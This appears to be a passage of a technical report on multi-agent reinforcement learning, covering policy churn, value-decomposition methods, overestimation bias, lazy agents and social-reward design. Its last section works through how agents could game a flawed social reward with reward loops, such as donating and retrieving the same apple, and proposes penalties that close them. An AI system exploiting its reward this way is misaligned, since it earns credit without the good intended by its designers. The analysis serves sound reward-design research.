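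The greedy action in a DQN changes often during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the share of replay-buffer states in which a single training update changed the greedy action. Across 15 Atari games, the average was about 9% for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger recurrent agent. At a rate of 10%, ten million updates would change the action in an average state a million times. When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

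In the game Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update after the score had stopped changing and learning seemed finished. The score can stay the same because many states offer several equally good actions, such as different routes to the same place.

To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues continued training from a well-trained agent under altered conditions. Flips remained common when the data came from a fixed policy, and also when the network learned from actual returns instead of its own estimates. Flips became much rarer when a linear function replaced the deep network. The researchers conclude that churn probably requires both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state. A DQN can therefore churn even when it is the only learner, and other learners add a further source of change.

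Churn also keeps a DQN trying different actions during training, even with $\epsilon$ set to zero. In many games, Double DQN still learned well when the researchers set $\epsilon$ to zero after the first 2% of training, because the changing greedy policy supplied enough variety. Performance often collapsed when they also made the agent act with its rarely updated target network, which removed most of the churn.

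### Some equilibria require random choices

In some games, the only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning agents choose at random with particular probabilities. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Any predictable choice loses to a player who anticipates it, so both must play heads half the time.

A social weight can also create a mixed equilibrium. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the lone defector gets 5, a weight of 1/2 produced a game of Chicken. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2.5 + 2p$ and defecting is worth $1.5 + 3.5p$. These are equal when $p$ is 2/3, so in one equilibrium each agent cooperates with probability 2/3. This is the only symmetric equilibrium, since in the others one agent always defects while the other always cooperates.

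A greedy policy can't represent the fair equilibrium, which requires mixing actions, because it picks one action in each state. The correct Q-values are equal at that equilibrium, so estimation error determines which action the agent takes. Epsilon-greedy exploration doesn't solve this, since it adds the same amount of randomness in every game. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, an agent cooperates either 95% or 5% of the time. A DQN that keeps switching between the two actions may cooperate two thirds of the time on average, but nothing in the algorithm adjusts the switching rate to produce that average.

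### Constant exploration and the gap between actions

Meylahn and Schäfer studied two tabular Q-learners that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and never stopped exploring. Each agent's state consisted of both players' last moves. With four possible states and two actions, each agent has 16 possible greedy strategies, so there are 256 possible strategy pairs.

Meylahn and Schäfer proved that if the learning rate is small enough, the agents return infinitely often to every pair of strategies in which each is the best response to some strategy. This happens because random moves can, by chance, look like any strategy for a while. If an agent's partner happens to play like a habitual cooperator for long enough, the agent learns the best response to a habitual cooperator. The agents therefore never settle on a final policy, and the useful measure is the share of time they spend in each one.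 Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture, but have not proved, that these shares eventually stop depending on the starting point.

To predict the shares, they compared two equilibria, always defecting and the Pavlov strategy described earlier, which restores cooperation after a defection. An agent leaves an equilibrium when the order of its two Q-values reverses in some state. For each equilibrium, they therefore found the smallest gap between the two Q-values in any state, and predicted that agents would spend more time in the equilibrium where this gap was larger.

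With this report's usual payoffs and negligible exploration, a player that defects once against a Pavlov partner gains 1 immediately, but in the next round both defect and the player gets 1 instead of 3. The gap in favour of cooperating is therefore $2\gamma - 1$. Under mutual defection, a player that cooperates once loses 1, so the gap in favour of defecting is 1. Since $\gamma < 1$, defection has the larger gap and should dominate.

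For general payoffs and exploration, write $C$ for the reward for mutual cooperation, $D$ for mutual defection, $L$ for the lone defector's reward and $V$ for its victim's. The prediction is that cooperation dominates when the discount factor exceeds

$$\gamma_c = \frac{2(L + D - C - V)}{(1-\epsilon)\,\big[\,2(C-D) - \epsilon\,(C + L - D - V)\,\big]}$$

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the predictions on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting points each and 200 million rounds per run. They scored them with macro F1, which is 1 for perfect classification and at most 0.5 for a rule that always gives the same answer. Most scores were between 0.85 and 0.95.

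The rule was best at predicting whether mutual defection would take up at least half of the time, scoring about 0.95. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting the same for mutual cooperation. Near the predicted boundary, the agents spent a lot of time exploiting each other, and even Pavlov players defect together briefly after a random mistake. A large gap for Pavlov therefore indicates that the group will escape constant defection, but not that it will cooperate most of the time.

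The tests used learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1. With lower rates, the results after 200 million rounds could still depend on the starting point. An ordinary training run is far shorter, so it may show only the first strategies a group happens to visit.

### Cooperation that doesn't last

In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) found a run in which cooperation appeared stable for about two million steps, then collapsed into a permanent oscillation. Two tabular agents without memory played the Prisoner's Dilemma with a payoff of 5 for the lone defector. They used Boltzmann action selection with a temperature of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.8. The agents began by cooperating with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and soon cooperated almost all the time until the collapse.

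The delay arises because Q-learning updates only the value of the action taken. While both agents cooperate, the value of cooperating approaches $3/(1-0.8) = 15$, and defecting against a cooperator is worth $5 + 0.8 \times 15 = 17$. An agent that still estimates this second value at 5 defects only about once in 22,000 steps, and each defection raises the estimate by just 0.12, so the agents keep cooperating even though defecting is worth more.

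The same lag drives the oscillation. An agent that mostly defects rarely updates its value for cooperating. When that value catches up, the agent cooperates more. Its partner now earns more by defecting, quickly learns this and almost stops cooperating. That lowers the first agent's rewards and makes its two Q-values more alike, so it cooperates even more, until eventually the roles reverse.

Goll and colleagues built a model that replaces the random updates with their averages. In earlier models of this kind, both actions' values changed at every step, and the agents settled within a few hundred steps. The new model has the same resting point, at which each agent cooperates about 23% of the time. At a temperature of 1, agents settle there if the discount factor is below about 0.75. Above that, even a slight difference between the agents' starting policies leads to lasting oscillation.

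The long cooperative phase also depended on the starting values. It did not occur when all estimates began high, because each action returned less than its estimate and the agents kept trying the alternative. A designer can therefore check whether cooperation under a social reward depends on low starting values. If it does, the agents may not have discovered defection yet.

### When exploration helps a group settle

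Exploration can also steady a group. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied actor-critic learners. Their exploration took the form of a bonus for keeping choices varied. If $z$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely one action is than another, and $\Delta Q$ is the difference between their values, then

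$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Delta Q - \eta z$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of exploration. Without exploration, a preference keeps growing as long as its action has the higher value, and it persists after the advantage disappears. With exploration, old preferences fade, so the agent needs a continuing advantage to maintain one.

Geng and colleagues proved that without exploration, no equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability can attract all nearby policies. In a two-state version of matching pennies with a discount factor of 0.95, starting policies that differed by 0.001 eventually diverged. With exploration ($\eta = 0.1$), ten different starting policies all converged to playing heads half the time.

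In a second game, cooperating reduced an agent's reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Any defection sent the pair into a degraded state with no rewards, which lasted 20 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.9 and weak exploration, about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation and the rest to defection. With intermediate exploration, all the starting policies that gave both actions some probability led to cooperation. Very strong exploration weakened cooperation by making the agents choose too randomly.

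These results don't contradict the endless changes that Meylahn and Schäfer found. Geng and colleagues assume that value estimates become accurate before policies change much, and their equations average out the effects of individual random moves. The equations leave out the chance sequences that push tabular Q-learners from one strategy to another and the lag that causes Goll and colleagues' oscillations. They also describe policies that change smoothly, unlike a DQN's.

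### The smallest sufficient weight is also the most fragile

The social weight affects stability by changing the gap between the actions' values. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth $3w - 1$ more than defecting, so the gap is zero at the threshold weight of 1/3 and grows as the weight rises above it. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the risk of a wrong choice as the probability that the difference between two actions' errors exceeds the gap between their true values. Even errors that average zero can therefore reverse the choice, which changes the data the agent collects.

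Suppose, for illustration, that the difference in errors is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Nobody has measured the standard deviation for DQNs with social rewards.

| Social weight | Gap in favour of cooperating | Chance that the network prefers defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.02 | 48% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.003% |

At a weight of 0.34, cooperation is the only equilibrium, but the network still chooses between cooperating and defecting almost at random. A larger weight also raises the Q-values, and the errors might grow with them, but at a weight of 1 the errors would have to be a hundred times as large to cancel the increase in the gap between the two actions' values.

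A flip at a low weight is also hard to notice. An agent that wrongly defects against a cooperator loses only 0.02 of its own modified reward, but its partner's task reward falls from 3 to 0. Flips between actions that are nearly equal in value do little harm in Pong, but in a social dilemma such actions can have very different effects on the agent's neighbour. Recording each agent's task reward separately would show the partner's loss.

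Whether a flip spreads depends on the form of the social term. If each agent's reward includes a share $w$ of its partner's payoff, the gap in favour of cooperating is $3w - 1$ whatever the partner does, so one agent's mistake doesn't change the other's best action. With a guilt coefficient of 0.5 and no envy, the gap is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the partner's probability of cooperating. If the partner flips from mostly cooperating to mostly defecting, the gap becomes negative and the agent should start defecting too, so a single error can lead to mutual defection.

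For agents with memory, a weight too small to remove the one-round dilemma may still change which policies they spend their time on. With a weight of 0.1, mutual cooperation is worth 3.3, mutual defection 1.1, lone defection 4 and lone cooperation 0.4. Defecting is still better in a single round, but in Meylahn and Schäfer's formula, with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the critical discount factor falls from 1.31, which no agent can have, to 0.81. A weight of 0.2 lowers it to 0.42. Meylahn and Schäfer did not test social rewards, so this too is only an illustration, but their formula applies to any payoffs that form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

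Besides raising the weight, a designer can change how the network learns small gaps. Schaul and colleagues found that Advantage Learning, which lowers the values of worse actions, widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) adds a final layer that supplies much of the value shared by all actions in a state. With two actions, the layer would let a network represent values of 402 and 401.98 with outputs of about 134, still 0.02 apart. On 57 Atari games, it improved DQN's overall performance and increased its action gaps. Neither method has been tested with social rewards.

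### Equal weights give everyone the same objective

When each agent gives every other agent's reward a weight of 1, they all maximise the group's total reward. Game theorists call this a *team* game. If one agent improves its policy while the others keep theirs, the total rises. With finitely many deterministic policies, these improvements must eventually end, so they can't cycle as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

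The best joint policy is an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the total any further. *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) uses the term *efficient* for an equilibrium that reaches this maximum. Worse equilibria may remain, however. In the stag hunt used earlier, the group totals are:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 8 | 4 |
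| **Hunt hare** | 4 | 6 |

If both hunt hare, an agent that switches alone lowers the total reward from 6 to 4, so both keep hunting hare, although hunting stag together would give 8. The social weight still makes this better equilibrium easier to reach. With a weight of 1, an agent should hunt stag if its partner does so more than one third of the time, whereas the threshold for a selfish agent is two thirds. A partner that explores at random therefore no longer leads it to choose hare.

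Agents may also fail to settle because they change policies at the same time. Suppose one agent hunts stag and the other hare. Each then switches to match the other, and they end up mismatched again. They can repeat this forever, even though they have the same objective. They would match if only one switched, so some algorithms include *inertia*, a chance that an agent keeps its old policy even when another looks better.

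The evidence on Q-learning in team games is mixed. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, reports convergence in repeated games, though not necessarily to the best equilibrium. A single learner that chooses everyone's actions avoids this problem but is impractical for large groups. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) notes that outcomes can be arbitrarily poor for the team under a looser definition of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium, which requires only that no agent would gain by committing in advance to ignore the group's joint plan.

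*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) presents a tabular method that provably leads to the best joint policy without agents observing one another's actions. Each agent keeps its basic policy fixed during long exploration phases so that the others can learn accurate Q-values. According to the survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent then compares its current result with its recent ones to judge whether the joint policy is the best available. Random switches to other policies let the group find better combinations. The proof requires phases long enough for accurate estimates and a switching rule that makes the group far less likely to leave the best joint policy than a worse one. An ordinary DQN meets neither condition, because it changes its policy while still estimating the values.

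### What neural networks add

The work on constant exploration, Boltzmann choice and team games described here concerns tables. In a table, an update after a round with a cooperator changes one entry and leaves the values for meeting a defector alone. In a network, it can change both. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, approximate the change at a state that was not in the training batch as

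$$\text{change in } Q(\bar s,\bar a) \approx \alpha\, k(\bar s,\bar a,s,a)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the error the network is correcting at $(s,a)$ and $k$ measures how strongly the two values depend on the same network weights. The more alike the network treats two situations, the more learning about one changes the other. These unintended changes alter later targets and actions, which then cause further changes.

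Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, samples a second batch at each update and penalises changes to the Q-values for that batch. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, this reduced how much Double DQN's values changed and how often its greedy action changed, and it improved scores. They also found unintended policy changes in PPO, so using a policy-gradient method doesn't remove the problem. They tested single learners. When other agents are learning too, the penalty could also slow an agent's response to real changes in their behaviour.

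A DQN's greedy policy stops changing when training stops, but it may not be a good one. If each update changes the action in 5% to 10% of states, the saved policy depends partly on which update came last. A designer can test several copies of the networks saved late in training, including combinations of agents saved at different times, and compare each agent's task reward. If the rewards vary widely, the group hadn't settled when training stopped.

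## Which errors in value estimates and credit grow with the number of agents?

Q-values are harder to learn in a larger group. The target in Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, and a team has far more joint actions than one agent has actions. Each agent's reward may also depend more on what the others did, which makes it harder to tell whether its own action helped.

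### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Neither estimate is biased, but the higher of the two is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. With five such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.94.

The error then builds up, because each target relies on estimates trained on earlier targets. If each maximum adds an error of 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the Q-values end up 49.5 too high.

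Uneven noise in the value estimates can do harm, although an equal error in every value would not. Suppose two states each offer five actions worth 10, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.1 in one state and 1 in the other. The highest estimate averages 10.1 in the first state and 11.2 in the second, so the agent prefers the second even though both are worth the same. With a social term, the noisier state could easily be the more crowded one, because more neighbours' rewards enter the total.

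Double DQN removes only part of this bias. Double Q-learning, the tabular method it is based on, can underestimate values instead. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) shows that both errors increase with the number of actions.

### From five actions to ten million

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the group. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, give a limit on the resulting bias. If $N$ agents have $|A|$ actions each and the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

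$$\text{bias} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln |A|^N} = \sigma\sqrt{2N\ln|A|}$$

The limit therefore grows with the square root of the number of agents. The table shows the limit for five actions per agent and $\sigma = 1$. The last column gives the average bias when all joint actions are equally good, which is the worst case.

| Agents | Joint actions | Upper limit on bias | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
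| 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The proof is short. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$ be standard normal errors, one for each joint action. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,E[\max Z]} \le E\big[e^{t\max Z}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{M} E\big[e^{tZ_k}\big] = M e^{t^2/2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms gives $E[\max Z] \le \ln M/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln M}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln M}$.

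This theorem assumes that every joint action has its own independent error, as in a table with ten million separate entries. Training such a table for ten agents is impractical, so practical methods compute the joint value from one value per agent, which changes how the errors combine.

### VDN and QMIX

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced VDN for teams that receive a single shared reward. It assumes that the value of a joint action is roughly a sum:

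$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far. During training, the program compares the sum with a target based on the team's reward and uses the difference to adjust every agent's network. Afterwards the agents can act separately, because if each takes the action with its own highest value, together they take the joint action with the highest sum.

The sum of payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma fits this form exactly. Each player contributes 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so the total is 6, 4 or 2.

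VDN estimates the team's value as a sum of one value per agent, but many games don't fit that form. *QMIX* (2018) uses an example in which one agent's first move selects which of two games both agents play next. In the first game, every outcome is worth 7. In the second, the team gets 8 if both agents choose their second action, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The closest sum puts the second game's best outcome at 6.5, so VDN chooses the first game and gets 7 instead of 8.

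QMIX finds the payoff of 8. It replaces the sum of the agents' values with a *mixing network*, whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. This ensures that the agents' separate best choices still form the best joint action. Other networks, called hypernetworks, set the mixing network's weights based on the state of the whole environment, so an agent's value can count for more in some states than in others.

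Neither method can represent a game in which one agent's best action depends on what another does. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) studies this with two agents that each decide whether to repair a component in a system with some redundancy. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping the system running is worth 3, one repaired component is enough to do so, and each repair costs 1. The net value is then 2 for one repair, 1 for two and 0 for none. If all four combinations of actions are equally common in the data, the closest-fitting sum of the agents' values is highest for two repairs, at 1.75. QMIX's closest fit gives 1.67 to every combination with at least one repair, so it doesn't distinguish a useful repair from a wasted one. The same problem arises when a group needs one agent to clean while the others harvest.

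### How mixing passes the bias on

VDN's target sums every agent's own maximum, so it also sums the errors in those maxima. If each agent has five actions with unit errors, each maximum can be about 1.2 too high, and the total for ten agents about 12 too high. Here the bias grows in proportion to the number of agents. This is consistent with the square-root formula because the noise in the sum also grows. The sum of ten independent unit errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, and multiplying the limit of 5.7 by this gives 18, ten times the limit for one agent.

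*Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a general version of this result. If raising one agent's value by 1 raises the joint value by at least $l$ and at most $L$, then with $N$ agents the joint target is too high by between $lN$ and $LN$ times the error in one agent's maximum.

They also show that training on such a target amplifies the error. If the target is too high by $\Delta y$ and the learning rate is $\alpha$, one update to the agents' values raises the joint value by about

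$$2\alpha\,\Delta y\,\big(m_1^2 + m_2^2 + \dots + m_N^2\big)$$

Here $m_i$ is the slope of the mixing network for agent $i$, which measures how strongly the joint value responds to that agent's value. With three agents, the sum is 3 if every slope is 1 and 12 if every slope is 2.

In VDN the slopes are always 1, but QMIX learns them, and they can keep growing. In *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021) trained three slow predators to surround a faster prey. QMIX's slopes kept growing, its value estimates rose without limit, and the predators' performance collapsed, even though QMIX was already using Double DQN. Clipped double Q-learning, which takes the lower of two estimates, slowed the growth of the agents' own values, but the slopes kept rising. A penalty on the slopes limited them early in training, but the agents' values grew instead. Combining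 the two methods also failed. VDN overestimated badly too, though its estimates rose more slowly towards the end.

StarCraft battles provide weaker evidence. In *Energy-based Surprise Minimization for Multi-Agent Value Factorization*, Suri, Shi and colleagues (2020) found that the gap between estimates and targets rose significantly in VDN and QMIX, and attributed this to individual errors adding up. But underestimation or a changing policy can also cause such a gap.

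### Lowering the targets

Pan and colleagues' remedy, RES, makes two changes to QMIX. The first penalises estimates that differ from the discounted reward the team went on to collect, which has the same effect as mixing that return into the target. If the target is 150, the return is 100 and the penalty strength is 0.5, the network in effect trains towards $(150 + 0.5\times100)/1.5 \approx 133$.

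RES also replaces the maximum in the target with a softmax average, which gives more weight to joint actions with higher values. The average covers only the best joint action and those that differ from it in one agent's action. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 41 joint actions instead of about ten million.

In tests with five seeds, RES did best in three of four small simulated tasks and matched the best methods in the fourth. It also beat QMIX on four StarCraft maps. RES took 5.2 hours to train on the predator task, compared with 4.8 for QMIX and 10.7 for a version of RES that averaged over every joint action. The slower version also performed worse, probably because its average included joint actions that the agents had rarely tried. The strength of the penalty needed tuning, since a weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse and a strong one slowed learning.

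Yang and colleagues' method, DEMAR, keeps several copies of both the agents' networks and the mixing network. Each target uses the lowest value from a random subset of the copies. A penalty also keeps the mixing weights small, which limits the slopes. DEMAR was the only method tested that learned stably on all three simulated tasks and all four noisy StarCraft maps, with five or six runs each. In a battle of five marines against six, neither the copies nor the penalty was enough alone. This fits the analysis, in which the bias enters through the targets and grows through the slopes.

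QSIM averages over the same small set of joint actions as RES, but gives more weight to those whose effects are similar to the best action's. It judges similarity using the internal representation of a network trained to predict what the agents will observe next. Li and colleagues compared the methods on eight StarCraft maps over five seeds, and the table gives median win rates for four of the maps.

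| Battle | QMIX | RES | QSIM with QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines against 9 | 69.4% | 84.4% | 96.6% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 76.0% | 16.5% | 97.9% |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 38.3% | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| 8 mixed units against 9 | 15.0% | 0.4% | 57.1% |

QSIM also brought the value estimates closer to the actual returns and added almost nothing to the training time. A plain average over the same joint actions also beat QMIX, so part of the gain comes from averaging itself. QSIM's advantage was smaller in a version of StarCraft with random units and starting positions, where the same action can have very different effects in different battles. RES performed poorly on two maps, which suggests that a remedy that works in one setting may need retuning in another.

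Li and colleagues prove that QSIM's target is never higher than the usual one. But the target is an average, so it can fall below the true value. This risk is greatest when the best joint action becomes disastrous if one agent deviates.

### Lazy agents

With a shared reward, an agent can also get credit or blame for something a teammate did. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of two soccer players who learn from their team's goals. Once one becomes the better shot, the team scores less when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. They call the weaker player a *lazy agent*. The problem appeared when one learner controlled both players' actions.

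Independent learners have a related problem, because an agent receives a reward unrelated to its own action when a teammate scores out of sight. In a larger team, most rewards are of this kind.

Sunehag and colleagues tested pairs of DQN-based agents in seven small grid tasks, with ten runs per method. In one task, Fetch, the agents carried objects back to a base, and the team earned 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. VDN did much better than independent learners or a single central learner. It also learned to divide the credit. An agent's own value rose just before it delivered an object, although the whole team received the reward.

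VDN didn't always prevent laziness. On a Fetch map with one narrow corridor, the problem persisted until both agents shared network weights. Sharing weights caused difficulties in another task, where one agent's apples were worth ten times as much as the other's.

Policy-gradient learners can become lazy too. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained two chasers to catch a runner for a shared reward. Independent PPO agents could do well in training, but they often learned to let their partner do the chasing. Their performance fell sharply when they were paired with an unfamiliar partner.

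A larger social weight adds more of the same noise. Suppose an agent has nine neighbours, and all ten task rewards vary independently with a variance of 1. If the agent adds each neighbour's reward to its own with weight $w$, the variance of its total is $1 + 9w^2$. The experience it needs to detect a difference between two actions is proportional to this variance divided by the square of the difference.

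The table applies this to two things the agent might learn: a skill that raises only its own reward, by 1, and a cooperative act that lowers its own reward by 1 and raises a neighbour's by 3, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One unit of experience is the amount the agent needs to learn the skill with no social term in its reward.

| Social weight | Variance of total reward | Experience to learn the skill | Experience to learn to cooperate |
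|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Cooperation doesn't pay |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 13 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |

A heavier weight makes the cooperative act easier to learn, because its benefit grows faster than the noise. But it makes the agent's own skills harder to learn, because their benefit stays the same while the noise grows. This could help explain why the PPO groups described earlier did better at the self-interest level than with a full team reward.

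One way to remove the noise is a *difference reward*, the team's reward minus what it would have been without the agent's action. If the team earned 10 and would otherwise have earned 7, the agent receives 3, and rewards that it didn't influence cancel out. The same subtraction could apply to a social term. However, as Sunehag and colleagues point out, someone has to know enough about the system to work out what would have happened without the action.

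### The climbing game

Agents sometimes settle for a poor outcome even though they all want the same thing. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) illustrated this with the climbing game, in which both agents receive the number shown.

| | Other: first | Other: second | Other: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
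| **Second action** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Third action** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome requires both agents to choose their first action. But the row agent's three actions earn an average of −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 against a partner that moves at random, and the column agent's earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore start by favouring their third action, and they earn 5 when both choose it. The row agent then finds that its second action earns 6. Once it has switched, the column agent finds that its own second action earns 7. They stay with these actions because any change by one agent alone would lower the reward.

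*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) calls this failure *relative overgeneralisation*. An agent prefers one action to another that would be better with the right partner, because the first does well on average across whatever its partner might do. If the column agent divides its other moves equally, the row agent should choose its first action only when the column agent chooses its own first action more than 61% of the time.

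Larger groups make this worse when success requires every agent to choose correctly. If each agent has three actions, one partner acting at random chooses correctly a third of the time, while nine such partners all choose correctly in only one of 19,683 rounds on average.

Value decomposition doesn't solve the problem. If all nine outcomes are equally common in the data, the closest-fitting sum of the agents' individual values assigns −9.2 to the best outcome and 8.8 to the outcome where both agents choose the third action. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) tries to correct this by giving better joint actions more weight during training, but it severely overestimated values in Pan and colleagues' predator task, as QMIX did.

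Optimistic learners work well when they store values in tables. Wei and Luke tuned each method for the game and ran it 10,000 times. Ordinary Q-learning found the best outcome in 1,661 runs, lenient learning in 9,999 and hysteretic learning in all 10,000. When the rewards were random but had the same averages, lenient learning still succeeded in 9,016 runs, but hysteretic learning succeeded in only 2,558. Random rewards also misled hysteretic learning in the delivery task described earlier.

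Deep learners mostly earned less than the maximum in the climbing game. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) tested nine algorithms on 25 rounds of the game, with five seeds each. The best possible total was 275. VDN and QMIX averaged 175 and independent DQNs 195, with wide variation between runs. Both versions of PPO earned exactly 175, or 7 a round, in every run.

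The benchmark also included a game in which the agents earn 10 if one chooses its first action and the other its third, and 2 if both choose their second. If both choose their first action or both their third, they incur a penalty. All nine algorithms earned about 10 a round when the penalty was zero, but about 2 when it was 25 or more. This is because, against a random partner, the first action has a higher average reward than the second only if the penalty is below 8.

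### What carries over to mixed motives?

Most of these experiments, like the tests of replay methods described earlier, used purely cooperative tasks, so no learner could gain by exploiting a teammate.

Overestimation affects any agent that learns from a maximum over value estimates, including a selfish one. It can grow with the number of joint actions, but this does not apply to independent learners. An independent learner with five actions takes the maximum over five estimates, however many neighbours it has. Its bias grows only if those estimates become noisier, which a social term in the reward could cause. In the earlier example with nine neighbours, a social term with a weight of 1 makes the standard deviation of the reward about 3.2 times as large.

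Misplaced credit remains a problem whenever an agent's reward includes other agents' outcomes. Relative overgeneralisation can also occur when motives are mixed, because a cooperative act may be rewarded only if others cooperate too. This is true of the stag hunt even when the agents are selfish. But lenient and hysteretic updates are riskier remedies when motives are mixed, for the reasons given earlier.

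VDN and QMIX require all agents to maximise the same quantity. If the agents give one another's payoffs a weight of 1, that quantity is the sum of their payoffs. With two agents and a weight of 0.5, one maximises $r_1 + 0.5\,r_2$ and the other $r_2 + 0.5\,r_1$, so they have no common joint value. Training them on the sum of payoffs would in effect raise the weight to 1, and a selfish newcomer could then exploit them, as it can any agent with that weight.

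RES has another weakness when partners change their behavior. It penalizes value estimates that stray from the returns stored in the replay buffer, and those returns depend on how the partners behaved at the time. If a partner has since learned to defect, the penalty that keeps values from growing out of control would also make the agent slower to learn that cooperating is no longer worthwhile.

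## How can a social reward be earned without the good it stands for?

A learner maximises the reward as the designer wrote it. If some behaviour earns the social term while giving up less of the agent's other reward than real help does, its Q-value is higher and a well-trained DQN will choose it. Further training doesn't fix this, because it only makes the Q-value estimates more accurate for the flawed reward. Two gaps between the social reward and the good it stands for have already come up: an equality score that rates mutual defection as highly as mutual cooperation, and norm-followers who earned high moral rewards while others exploited them.

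### An apple that goes nowhere

Suppose an agent has enough apples to survive and stands next to a donation box. When it gives an apple, it loses 1 point of task reward and earns a bonus of 0.7, which is multiplied by a social weight of 2 to give 1.4. Taking an apple out of the box earns the point back and is not penalized. Finding a fresh apple takes four steps and earns 1 point. The table compares three ways of using 500 steps, without discounting.

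| Behaviour | Apples added to the box | Bonus before weighting | Total reward | Total with a penalty for needless withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and keep | 0 | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| Gather and give | 100 | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| Give one apple and take it back, repeatedly | 0 | 175 | 350 | −150 |

The agent that moves one apple in and out earns two and a half times as much reward as the agent that gives away 100. Its ethical score is higher by the same factor, so a designer who tracked only that score would think it was more generous. The loop is also easy to learn because its reward is immediate, while the value of gathering has to spread back over several steps.

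The last column adds a penalty of 1 for taking an apple without needing it, a rule from the ethical gathering game described earlier. After weighting, the agent now loses 0.6 on each loop. A larger social weight would not have solved the problem, because it multiplies both the bonus and the penalty. The penalty has to exceed the bonus. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent would still gain 0.4 on each loop and would go back to looping when it had no apples left to gather.

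An agent can also exploit a mismatch between the conditions for the bonus and the penalty. Suppose an agent needs 40 apples, and any agent holding 40 or more gets the bonus for giving one away. An agent with exactly 40 can give one away, then take it back without penalty because 39 is less than it needs. Even if the agent loses a point for each step it spends below 40, it still gains 0.4 each time it repeats the loop. Giving the bonus only to agents with more than 40 apples prevents this.

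Exempting agents from a penalty can also let them earn rewards repeatedly without doing any good. Woodgate and colleagues rewarded their berry harvesters with 0.4 for raising the well-being of the worst-off agent, and penalised them only if they could have raised it and did not. Suppose two agents can each survive eight more steps, and a berry is worth two. If one throws a berry to the other, they have six and ten. The thrower is not penalised, because neither agent could have raised the minimum alone. The other then throws the berry back and earns 0.4 for raising the minimum to eight again. Both could collect rewards indefinitely by taking turns. A penalty for every fall in the minimum would cancel the gain, but it would bring back the problem that the exemption was meant to solve. The worst-off agents fared better in the experiments, so the harvesters evidently did not rely on this exchange.

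### Potential-based shaping

*Potential-based shaping* removes such loops by design. The designer assigns each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward

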